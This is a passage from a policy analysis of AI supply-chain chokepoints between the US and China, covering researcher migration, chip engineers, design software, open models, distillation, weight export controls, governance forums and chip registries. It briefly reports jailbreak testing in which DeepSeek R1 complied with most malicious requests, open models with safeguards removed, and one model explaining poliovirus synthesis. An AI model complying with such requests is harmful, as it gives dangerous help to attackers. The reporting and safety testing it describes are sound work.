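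The result depends on how "top" is defined. MacroPolo also looked at authors whom NeurIPS chose to give talks, roughly the best 2%, and found that far more of them still worked in the United States than in any other country. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a much broader group of AI authors and inventors, with about 220,000 in the United States.

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year alone. This means the number had already fallen by about 45% before last year's drop. Some of that drop may come from people being slow to update their public profiles. The data also cover talent outside China, so they may miss researchers arriving from there.

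### Who stays and who goes back

Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were working or studying at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. Similarly, an older CSET study found that 91% of Chinese students with American doctorates in AI were still in the United States five years after graduating.

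The sample was only a hundred people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. The few who returned also mattered out of proportion to their number. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Five others became professors at leading Chinese universities.

A study of DeepSeek's staff seems to contradict this. The Hoover Institution (2026) examined the 356 researchers who wrote the company's seven main papers and found that 70.3% of those who had moved between countries ended up in China. It concludes that American institutions "train researchers who leave".

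But 70.3% isn't a return rate, because Hoover started with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company and looked back at their careers. That method would miss almost everyone who studied in the United States and then joined Google. If 1,000 Chinese researchers trained in America and 100 went home, a survey of Chinese companies would find mainly those 100. Carnegie started with people in the United States and followed them forward, which is the right way to measure how many stay.

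Hoover's data are better evidence on whether China needs researchers with foreign training. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations Hoover could identify, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Experience abroad was more common among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only 10 of whom had never left. But it was often brief. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Johnston and Zegart, 2025) found that 63% of the authors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States.

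DeepSeek is only one company, but it shows that a Chinese laboratory can build near-frontier models with staff trained mostly in China. Cutting off Chinese researchers' access to American training today would deny China something it can largely provide for itself.

### What engineers carry in their heads

Chip engineers are harder to replace because much of their knowledge is tacit, meaning they gain it through practice and can't fully write it down. An engineer may know from experience which of hundreds of settings to change when a machine starts ruining wafers. A rival might learn this by hiring the engineer but wouldn't learn it from a stolen manual.

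Liang Mong-song's career is a well-documented example. He helped develop several generations of chip technology at TSMC, left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued to protect its trade secrets, and Taiwanese courts barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, whose most advanced chips were then 28-nanometre ones. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022.

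In a resignation letter that became public in December 2020, Liang, who ultimately stayed, wrote that he and about 2,000 engineers had done in three years what would take most companies at least ten. He had an interest in making that claim, and SMIC also had state money, other recruits from TSMC and ASML's immersion machines. Still, the speed suggests that he brought knowledge of which approaches would work and in what order to try them.

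He couldn't bring the equipment. He wrote in his letter that work on 5- and 3-nanometre chips had begun but was waiting for EUV machines. SMIC also didn't match TSMC's yields.

Former ASML employees worked on China's prototype EUV machine, but Reuters reported in late 2025 that it had not yet made working chips, though it could produce EUV light. High-precision optics were a particular problem, because Zeiss makes them and ASML's former staff had less experience making them.

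The pool of such people is small. In an older brief, CSET counted about 1,100 Chinese nationals at chip-equipment companies outside China. Few of them returned to China, but those who did often got top jobs.

### American limits on visas, knowledge and work

American visa rules limit which skilled people can enter the country. The main visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, is for jobs that normally need at least a bachelor's degree, which excludes many technicians. In September 2025 Trump began requiring a $100,000 payment for many new applicants from abroad, a rule initially set to last a year. A leading AI company can afford that for a star researcher, but a university hiring a young one usually can't. A 2020 proclamation also bars graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that support China's military.

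FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that international enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9% between 2024 and 2025, mainly because 24% fewer master's students came from India. This decline affects the future supply of engineers more than the present supply of leading researchers.

Once foreign workers are in the United States, export law limits what employers can show them. Under BIS's Part 734, giving controlled technology to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so someone born in China who later became Canadian counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign.

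BIS exempted deemed exports from the new licence requirements in its 2022 chip rules, although older controls on chip technology still apply. CSET similarly recommended requiring fewer deemed-export licences and deciding on them faster, so that foreign engineers would stay and contribute to American industry, but it also wanted tighter controls on sending technical data to China.

The 2022 rules also restrict what Americans do abroad. US citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States need a licence to help Chinese plants make advanced chips, for example by servicing a machine, even one that contains nothing American. Since 2023 BIS has exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or close allies. An American at ASML is therefore exempt, but one at a Chinese toolmaker may have to choose between the job and US citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of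 the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, has since given up his American citizenship.

### Chinese limits on travel

China tries to keep skilled people in the country. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May 2026 that some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and managers of state companies, but applying them to people at private firms was unusual. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. By autumn, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

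A regulation that took effect on 15 September also lets officials ban citizens from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on technology exports. The lawyers 宋 and 管 note in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that the regulation doesn't create a general requirement for permission to leave. But its terms are vague, and Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), says outsiders will learn how far it reaches only from actual cases.

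In one prominent case under earlier powers, Chinese authorities reportedly barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its $2 billion sale to Meta, and later ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

These limits may keep some secrets in China, but they also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. A founder who wants to work with foreign investors might start the company elsewhere.

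Democracies restrict travel too, though more narrowly. Since 2022 Taiwan has required people who work on certain government-funded core technologies to get approval before visiting mainland China. The requirement continues for a period after they leave the job. This rule is easier to challenge than an official list of important people because its conditions are published and Taiwan's courts are independent.

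### Attracting people and shutting them out

A host country that turns away a researcher loses all the work that person would have done there, and the researcher may go to work for China instead. Refusing to sell China a chip has a smaller downside, because the company loses only one sale.

If the United States had excluded all 100 researchers in Carnegie's sample in 2019, it would have stopped 10 from taking what they learned there back to China, but lost 87 who were still at American institutions six years later. By this rough calculation, exclusion would have been worthwhile only if the average returner did almost nine times as much harm to American interests as the average researcher who stayed did good. Yang might meet that threshold, but nobody could have identified him in advance. The calculation also leaves out what the 87 might have done for Chinese companies if they had been excluded.

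Screening individuals should do less harm than excluding everyone, but it can still drive people away. Sheehan and Zhuang describe high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The high stay rate suggests that most put up with it. But Carnegie's sample doesn't include researchers who chose not to come, and the falling share at American institutions suggests that more are making that choice.

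Automated AI research could make researchers less scarce. If AI systems did four-fifths of the work in almost no time, each researcher could complete up to five times as many projects. A laboratory with few researchers could then compete more easily if it had enough chips to run those systems. Computing power would matter more as a chokepoint, and talent would matter less. The people who direct the remaining fifth of the work might become more valuable, but a company would need fewer of them.

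### Which groups can democracies hold?

**AI researchers** are not a chokepoint, because China trains enough of its own and many of the ideas are public. The United States has an advantage in attracting researchers, but it can lose that advantage through its own visa policy. The best way to check whether this is happening would be to repeat Carnegie's study with people who arrived after 2022. The conclusion that researchers are not a chokepoint would be wrong if Chinese laboratories fell well behind despite having enough chips, because that would suggest they lacked knowledge that only a few people elsewhere had.

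**Process and lithography engineers** are a partial chokepoint, and for EUV they will probably remain one into the 2030s. They are few, their knowledge is mostly secret, and rivals need years to develop it. But democracies can't control engineers the way they control machines. Good pay, trade-secret law and licence requirements for a short list of unpublished techniques are likely to work better than suspicion of everyone born in China. If a Chinese factory began ordinary production with a domestic EUV machine, it would already have most of the know-how these measures protect.

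**Technicians** give democracies little lasting power over China. CXMT kept growing after American suppliers began withdrawing their staff. ASML's staff may be harder to replace, which is why their withdrawal is disputed.

Technicians matter more to democracies' own supply. TSMC blamed a delay at its first Arizona plant partly on a shortage of workers who could install its equipment, and brought in experienced people from Taiwan. In September 2025 American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia, which Hyundai expected to delay the plant by at least two to three months. A government that wants new chip factories at home should make it easier for foreign technicians to come for a year or two and train local staff.

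## Architectures, design software and model weights

Much of what skilled people know ends up in files, such as chip designs, training code and the weights of finished models. Someone can copy a file across a border in minutes, and the owner still has the original. To control a file, a government usually has to act before anyone copies it, or control something needed to use the copy.

### What "architecture" means

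In AI, "architecture" can mean the set of instructions a chip can execute or the mathematical design of a model. Different parties own these architectures, and some have no owner who could withhold them.

A chip's instruction set is the list of commands it can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. Intel and AMD control x86, which many servers use. Arm licenses its own instruction set along with ready-made circuit designs. In Lin's data, American firms had 52% of the market for such designs and Arm had 43%, so together they could refuse a new customer most of the designs it might want. In 2022 Arm reportedly decided not to offer Alibaba its most powerful server designs, because it didn't expect the British and American governments to license the sale.

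But instruction sets are a weak chokepoint for AI. Chinese companies can use RISC-V, an instruction set that began at the University of California, Berkeley, and that anyone may use for free. The organisation that maintains it moved to Switzerland in 2020, after members worried about American trade restrictions. A company that adopts RISC-V still has to design a fast processor and get programs to run on it, but nobody can withhold the standard. AI accelerators also don't depend on Arm or x86 for their main calculations, since Nvidia and Huawei use their own instruction sets.

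CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips, including tools and large libraries of routines that Nvidia has been improving for nearly twenty years. It is free but made for Nvidia's chips, so a company that switches to Huawei's has to replace or rewrite any code that relies on CUDA. Nvidia could stop giving Chinese customers updates, but the copies they already have would keep working, and they would lose one of their main reasons for staying with Nvidia. CUDA is therefore more useful for keeping China dependent than for slowing it down.

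That dependence is weakening. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips and software. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether these systems can sustain long training runs.

Model architectures are harder still to withhold. Google researchers published the transformer, the basis of almost all large language models, in 2017, and Google can't take the idea back. A transformer turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers. At every layer, it calculates how relevant the other fragments are to each one and mixes in their numbers accordingly.

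Later improvements can save a lot of computing power, and their inventors don't always publish them. In a "mixture of experts", for example, only a small part of the model processes each fragment of text. DeepSeek has described its version in detail. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.AI claims that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), match models three or four times as large. Chip shortages give Chinese developers a strong reason to look for such designs.

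### Chip-design software

A modern chip has billions of transistors, far too many for engineers to arrange by hand. Design software turns their description of what the chip should do into circuits, places and wires those circuits, and checks the layout against the factory's rules. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate this market, with a combined share of 74% according to Akimitsu. Siemens is German, but its design-software business is based in the United States.

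Design software is easier to copy than a lithography machine, but a copy goes out of date. Each new manufacturing process has its own rules, and the software companies work with the factory to update their tools. A pirated copy would probably remain useful for an older process for years, but it would be a poor tool for designing chips for TSMC's newest process.

The US government tried using this leverage in 2025. In late May the Commerce Department told the three companies that they needed licences to sell design software to China. Synopsys, which had earned about 16% of its revenue from China in its previous financial year, halted sales there and suspended its financial forecasts. In early July the department lifted the requirement as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to resume approving rare-earth exports.

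Washington could stop official sales quickly. But nobody learned how long Chinese designers could have managed without the software, because they could keep using much of what they had installed, and the restriction lasted only six weeks, while a design project takes two or three years. The software gave the United States something to bargain with, but China had a chokepoint of its own, and the United States lifted the restriction in exchange for minerals it needed.

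A longer ban would also have to deal with buyers who hide their identity. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over earlier sales to a Chinese military university, which had bought through a front company.

Democracies can probably use design software to put pressure on China for a year or two, especially over chips for the newest processes. They shouldn't count on that pressure lasting a decade, because Chinese firms such as Empyrean already sell tools for parts of the work. Restricting the software also adds little to existing controls on AI, since a Chinese designer who can't get an advanced accelerator made gains little from being able to design one. If a Chinese company designed an advanced accelerator entirely with domestic tools, democracies would lose most of even the short-term pressure.

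### How far behind are open models?

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the outputs. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In late 2024, using a different method, it had put the gap at about a year. These estimates rely on benchmarks, which developers can train their models to do well on. They also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released, so the real gap may be wider.

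Open models are popular as well as good. Akimitsu puts Chinese open models at about 66% of OpenRouter usage in July 2026, but gives the same figure for all models from Chinese developers, open and closed, so the share for open models alone may be slightly lower. The figure also leaves out people who run downloaded models on their own machines, and counting them would raise it.

### Training on another model's answers

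One reason for the small gap is distillation. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains a weaker model to answer in the same way. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that the practice had spread from research into industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Distillation can transfer chosen skills to a smaller model, but it can't reproduce everything the stronger model does or remove the need for advanced chips.

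In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. That month, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model's performance and credits architectural changes.

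Even 200 million exchanges are little data compared with a full training run. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), they would total 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 74 times as many. This fits what Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA, that distillation matters mainly in post-training, when a developer refines a model that already has its basic abilities. Pretraining, which builds those abilities, takes far more computing power.

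China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique, and its spokesperson threatens retaliation if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American developers use Chinese models in a similar way. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) relays a report that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. However, Kimi's weights are public, while the American complaints concern closed models whose owners forbid distillation.

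Companies can block suspicious accounts, but according to Tom's Hardware, foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. One person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company turned to Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil.

The blocking still seems to have some effect. Z.AI missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards, according to a source in The Business Times. The delay began too early for the new rule on rented computing power to be its main cause.

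### What happened to the controls on weights

According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, the AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for model weights would have been the first American export control on them. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the rule, notes that it exempted published weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to a single foreign company, but not to publish them.

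When BIS rescinded the unenforced rule in November 2026, it also deleted a related provision that extended American law to some weights produced abroad, according to National Law Review. BIS thus gave up a control on finished models, but in the same document it tightened access to rented chips, which provide the computing power needed to make them.

The government can still try to restrict a particular model by writing to its developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Two weeks later the department let listed trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie,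 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*).

The order may not have been lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that handing over weights is probably an export of technology, but doubts that answering a user's question is, because the user never sees the weights or the code. The export rules don't treat showing a program's compiled code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though people can reconstruct the source code from it. This weakens a reply the department could make, that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers.

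Whatever the courts decide, a single letter was enough to end worldwide access to a hosted model, which would not be possible with a model whose weights are already public.

### Are secrets the most important thing to guard?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories were doing far too little to protect their weights and training methods. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of an expensive training run without needing the chips, electricity or staff that produced it. A stolen method that makes training five times as efficient lets a laboratory train an equally good model with a fifth of the computing power. The American lead in computing power is between fivefold and tenfold, so one or two such methods could cancel much of it.

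Others reply that ideas spread too fast for secrecy to help much. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released R1, which had a similar ability, in January 2025 and published its method. Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. An essay in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying rivals access to AI keeps the United States ahead.

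The four-month lag supports this reply as far as methods are concerned. If secret methods gave closed laboratories a large and lasting advantage, companies without them should be further behind. But the lag is short partly because of distillation, so it may grow as American companies get better at blocking distillation.

Matching a model still takes a lot of computing power, even for someone who knows how. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is:

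training calculations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The same run would take about five months on 757 H100s, the most a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence. A run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold for the old control on weights, would take more than 12 years on those H100s.

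Training has become more efficient since DeepSeek-V3 was released in 2024, but developers have mostly used the gains to train better models. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the wait for the next one could grow from six months to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its foreign computing power, because capacity in China couldn't make up the difference. The forecast comes from an unnamed source, but it is consistent with Moonshot's increased efforts to rent chips in Europe.

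Computing power is therefore a better long-term chokepoint than training methods. Keeping a method secret may gain a few months, which could be valuable if AI soon starts improving itself very quickly but would matter much less if progress stays gradual. This conclusion would change if Chinese developers had plenty of chips and still fell a year or more behind, because secret methods would then be the most likely explanation.

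Weights deserve stronger protection than methods, since stealing them is the one way to get a leading model without the computing power to train it. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, and would have to steal again to get later versions. Better security at the laboratories would help more than export licensing, which thieves would bypass. A 2024 RAND study identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, so encrypting the files is not enough.

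### Relying on Chinese open models

Companies and universities in democracies now build products and research on Chinese open models. This dependence on China differs from dependence on its gallium, because a German manufacturer that has downloaded Kimi K3 can run it indefinitely, whatever Moonshot or the Chinese government decides. In June, Anthropic's customers had no such protection against a US government decision.

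This protection doesn't cover the next version. Moonshot could stop publishing its weights, or Beijing could order it to, and users would be left with a model that gradually fell behind. It also doesn't cover people who use a model through the developer's own service in China, because the developer can cut them off and see what they send.

Users also can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. The department isn't a neutral judge of Chinese competitors, and those models are now old, but a company can run similar tests on any open model before relying on it.

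Some of the danger comes from open publication, whatever the developer's nationality. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall them after release and that users can remove their safeguards. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes a test in which a researcher asked a Chinese model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy thinks governments could ban open models that fail safety reviews, because most users get them from websites and cloud companies that the law can reach. A ban would probably work on ordinary businesses, but it wouldn't stop a foreign government or a determined group that already had a copy.

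A general ban on Chinese models would be much harder to justify. It would deprive users of cheap systems that no foreign supplier can switch off, while doing little harm to Chinese developers. A better response is to make sure that democracies also publish good models. Just Security argues that ending US development of open models probably wouldn't slow China's progress and would push users in other countries towards Chinese ones. In August 2026, Meta was planning to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to MacCarthy.

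Chinese companies could also download an American open model, so a government trying to slow China might object to releasing one. The objection is strong if the model is well ahead of anything China has published, but weak if it only matches the best Chinese open models, since it would then give Chinese developers little they lack and give customers in democracies a second source.

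## Governance institutions

Most governments can write their own AI rules, so an international institution is a chokepoint only if others can't act without it. It may have exclusive legal authority, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has over American export licences. Its rules may be hard to ignore, even if they are voluntary, because customers expect companies to follow them or laws call for it. Or its procedures may let one member block all the others.

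A veto in an institution loses most of its force if the other members can work through another one, so analysts need to check institutions for substitutes, just as they check machines and minerals.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom, the Cold War predecessor of the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 17 members and excluded the Soviet bloc. After the Soviet Union fell, Western governments wanted Russia to trade normally in high technology, so they replaced CoCom with a body Russia could join. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* dates the agreement on the new body to December 1995. Wassenaar's 42 members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

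The members add items only by consensus, so any of them can keep an item off the lists. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 cited reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. Russia also keeps out new members, as The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) describes. The other members can't easily expel Russia because it wouldn't vote for its own removal, according to an analysis cited by WorldECR (2024).

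Russia's veto hurt the EU more than the United States. BIS can add an item to the American list by itself, but the European Commission can amend the EU's common list only to reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted. In practice, Russia could therefore keep an item off the EU list. National governments could still act alone, as the Netherlands did with lithography machines, but their rules covered only their own exporters.

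In May 2025, EU member states bypassed Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement by confirming commitments they had made outside its consensus process. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the Commission then added advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and quantum technology to the EU's export control list.

The latest EU list, which took effect on 20 November 2026, adds data-centre chips with a total processing performance between 1,600 and 6,000 if that performance divided by the area of their advanced logic, in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Chips at 6,000 or above were already covered. The new entry doesn't cover Nvidia's H20, which has a performance of about 2,370 and an area of about 814 square millimetres, a ratio of 2.9. The additions for chipmaking probably matter more, because Europe makes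 few AI chips. They include machines that coat wafers with EUV photoresist and machines that inspect EUV masks.

The United States found another way to coordinate export controls without Russia. In September 2024 BIS introduced controls with a licence exception for countries that adopt equivalent ones, which gives allies a reason to match them. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* treats this as an early step towards a new regime. The 2023 agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking machines was looser. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* reports that some officials called it an "understanding" instead of a deal because the three governments still had details to settle.

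The Wassenaar Arrangement still works for less contested goods. Its members updated their control lists in 2025 (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*). But SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, finds that Russia's veto has led a growing number of states to adopt the blocked controls on their own.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is no longer a chokepoint for controls on AI chips, but Russia's veto there did cause delay. The EU took more than three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine to work around it. The EU's solution may only have moved the veto to its member states, which have to accept each new commitment. If one of them began refusing, new EU controls could be blocked again.

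### Technical standards

A technical standard describes how a product should work or how a company should test it. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42. A project starts if two-thirds of the voting members support it and enough of them promise to provide experts. A working group writes a draft, and the national members comment on it and vote. No country has a veto, and the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

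Governments are members of the ITU, a UN agency for telecommunications, and companies can join to propose and draft text. The ITU circulates most technical drafts for comment and approves them if nobody raises a serious objection. A single government at the approval meeting can block a draft that could affect regulation.

In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom had proposed ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Critics objected that the drafts went beyond technical details to recommend uses, such as police monitoring of public places. They were concerned that poorer countries often adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the experts to write their own.

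There is little evidence that such standards gave China control. In the same year, Steven Feldstein found in his index for the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese companies were already supplying AI surveillance technology to 63 countries, often with cheap loans. Price and credit are a simpler explanation for those sales. A published standard can even weaken a supplier's position, because other companies can build products that meet it.

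Patents could change this, but companies that contribute patented technology to a standard usually promise to license it on reasonable terms. In 2016 the mobile industry chose Huawei's preferred coding method for part of 5G. Huawei gained royalties and prestige, but it couldn't use the standard to cut off rivals, and the standard didn't protect it when the United States cut its chip supply in 2020.

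China has also tried to impose a standard by law. In 2003 it announced that Wi-Fi devices sold in China would have to use WAPI, a security standard whose encryption only selected Chinese companies could license. It shelved the requirement in 2004 after American objections, and ISO and IEC rejected WAPI in 2006.

Excluding a rival from standards work can also keep a country's own companies away. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies became reluctant to join standards meetings that Huawei attended, because sharing technology there might require a licence. BIS had to write an exemption in 2020 so that they could return.

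Standards are harder to ignore when laws refer to them. World Trade Organization rules generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a company following the official European standards meets the matching legal requirements. These rules give influence to the people who write standards, but they rarely let one state decide who gets an AI input. That could change if a large market required certification to a Chinese-led standard and only Chinese laboratories could issue the certificate.

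### Coalitions and forums

Governments also cooperate on AI through looser groups. None of the four below can order a company to withhold a chip or stop training a model. The count for Pax Silica comes from ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and the count for China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) comes from La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

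| Group | Members | Powers | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories in August, led by the US | Coordinates supply-chain projects; not binding | Setting up working groups |
| WAICO | 38 founding states, led by China | Votes on its own work; civilian AI only | Ratifications under way |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Shares tests and methods | Renamed in December 2025 |
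| US–China AI dialogue | Two governments | None published | Announced in September |

**Pax Silica** began in December 2025 with seven signatories. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some people describe it as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. But the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent that introduced no new chip policies. Cytera's *Pax Silica* argues that the initiative still needs to define who qualifies and what partners must do.

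Ten participants signed a second declaration on 15 November 2026, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints. It reaffirms cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies", so each government keeps its own controls. The signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* reported when the Netherlands joined in June that Taiwan had been invited but hadn't signed even the original declaration.

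Membership doesn't guarantee access to American chips either. Singapore was a founding signatory and also signed the November declaration, but four days later a new BIS rule required licences for advanced AI chips going there. BIS therefore still holds the power to refuse chips.

WAICO has a more formal structure. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and others joined later. No G7 or EU country was an original signatory. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. WAICO has held its first summit, in Beijing.

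Each member has one vote. If members can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, as long as two-thirds of all members attend (Magliveras, 2026). With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough if only those 26 voted, so China has no formal veto. Magliveras, a law professor, warns that the treaty enters into force after only three ratifications. With three members, two could make decisions that many later members would inherit.

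China's influence is more likely to come through money and staff. Anna Sytnik, a Russian foreign-policy specialist writing in *Kommersant*, notes that the agreement doesn't limit how much one donor can give or require a public register of contributions. It also doesn't provide for a permanent, independent body of scientific experts. *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, in the Tehran Times, reports that Iran called at the summit for affordable access to computing power and models. If China supplied these through WAICO, recipients could come to depend on China, but China could also create that dependence through bilateral deals.

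Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining a rival Chinese system could lose their place in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan already belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, and Singapore is considering an invitation to WAICO. Expulsion would be a serious threat only if membership brought benefits that a country couldn't get elsewhere.

The network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members, which don't include China, have tested models together and compared their methods, but the network can't approve or block a model. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that suggests a narrower, more technical role.

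**The US–China dialogue** has the right members for an agreement on restraint but the least structure, and either government can end it by not turning up. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* describes the dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to set limits on the rivalry. Earlier contacts produced little. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they provided no way to verify compliance.

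### Counting chips under an agreement

An agreement to restrain AI would need a body that could check compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions. Governments would regulate large training runs at home, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set common standards and monitor them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met those standards could import advanced AI chips, which would give countries a reason to take part. The United States and its allies could also train frontier models in a joint project with companies.

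Counting AI chips is feasible because few companies make the important parts. Belfield notes that each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He also cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so inspectors could ignore almost all chips.

A basic registry would need reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and now also from Huawei and SMIC, which would report the accelerators made in China. Each chip would have an identity number, and companies would record every transfer until the chip was destroyed. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible.

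Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a fraction *f* of the registered chips has gone missing and inspectors check *n* at random, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10,000 chips out of a million are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only 1,000 are missing, the chance falls to 26%. The method also cannot detect chips that nobody registered, so inspectors would have to watch the factories as well.

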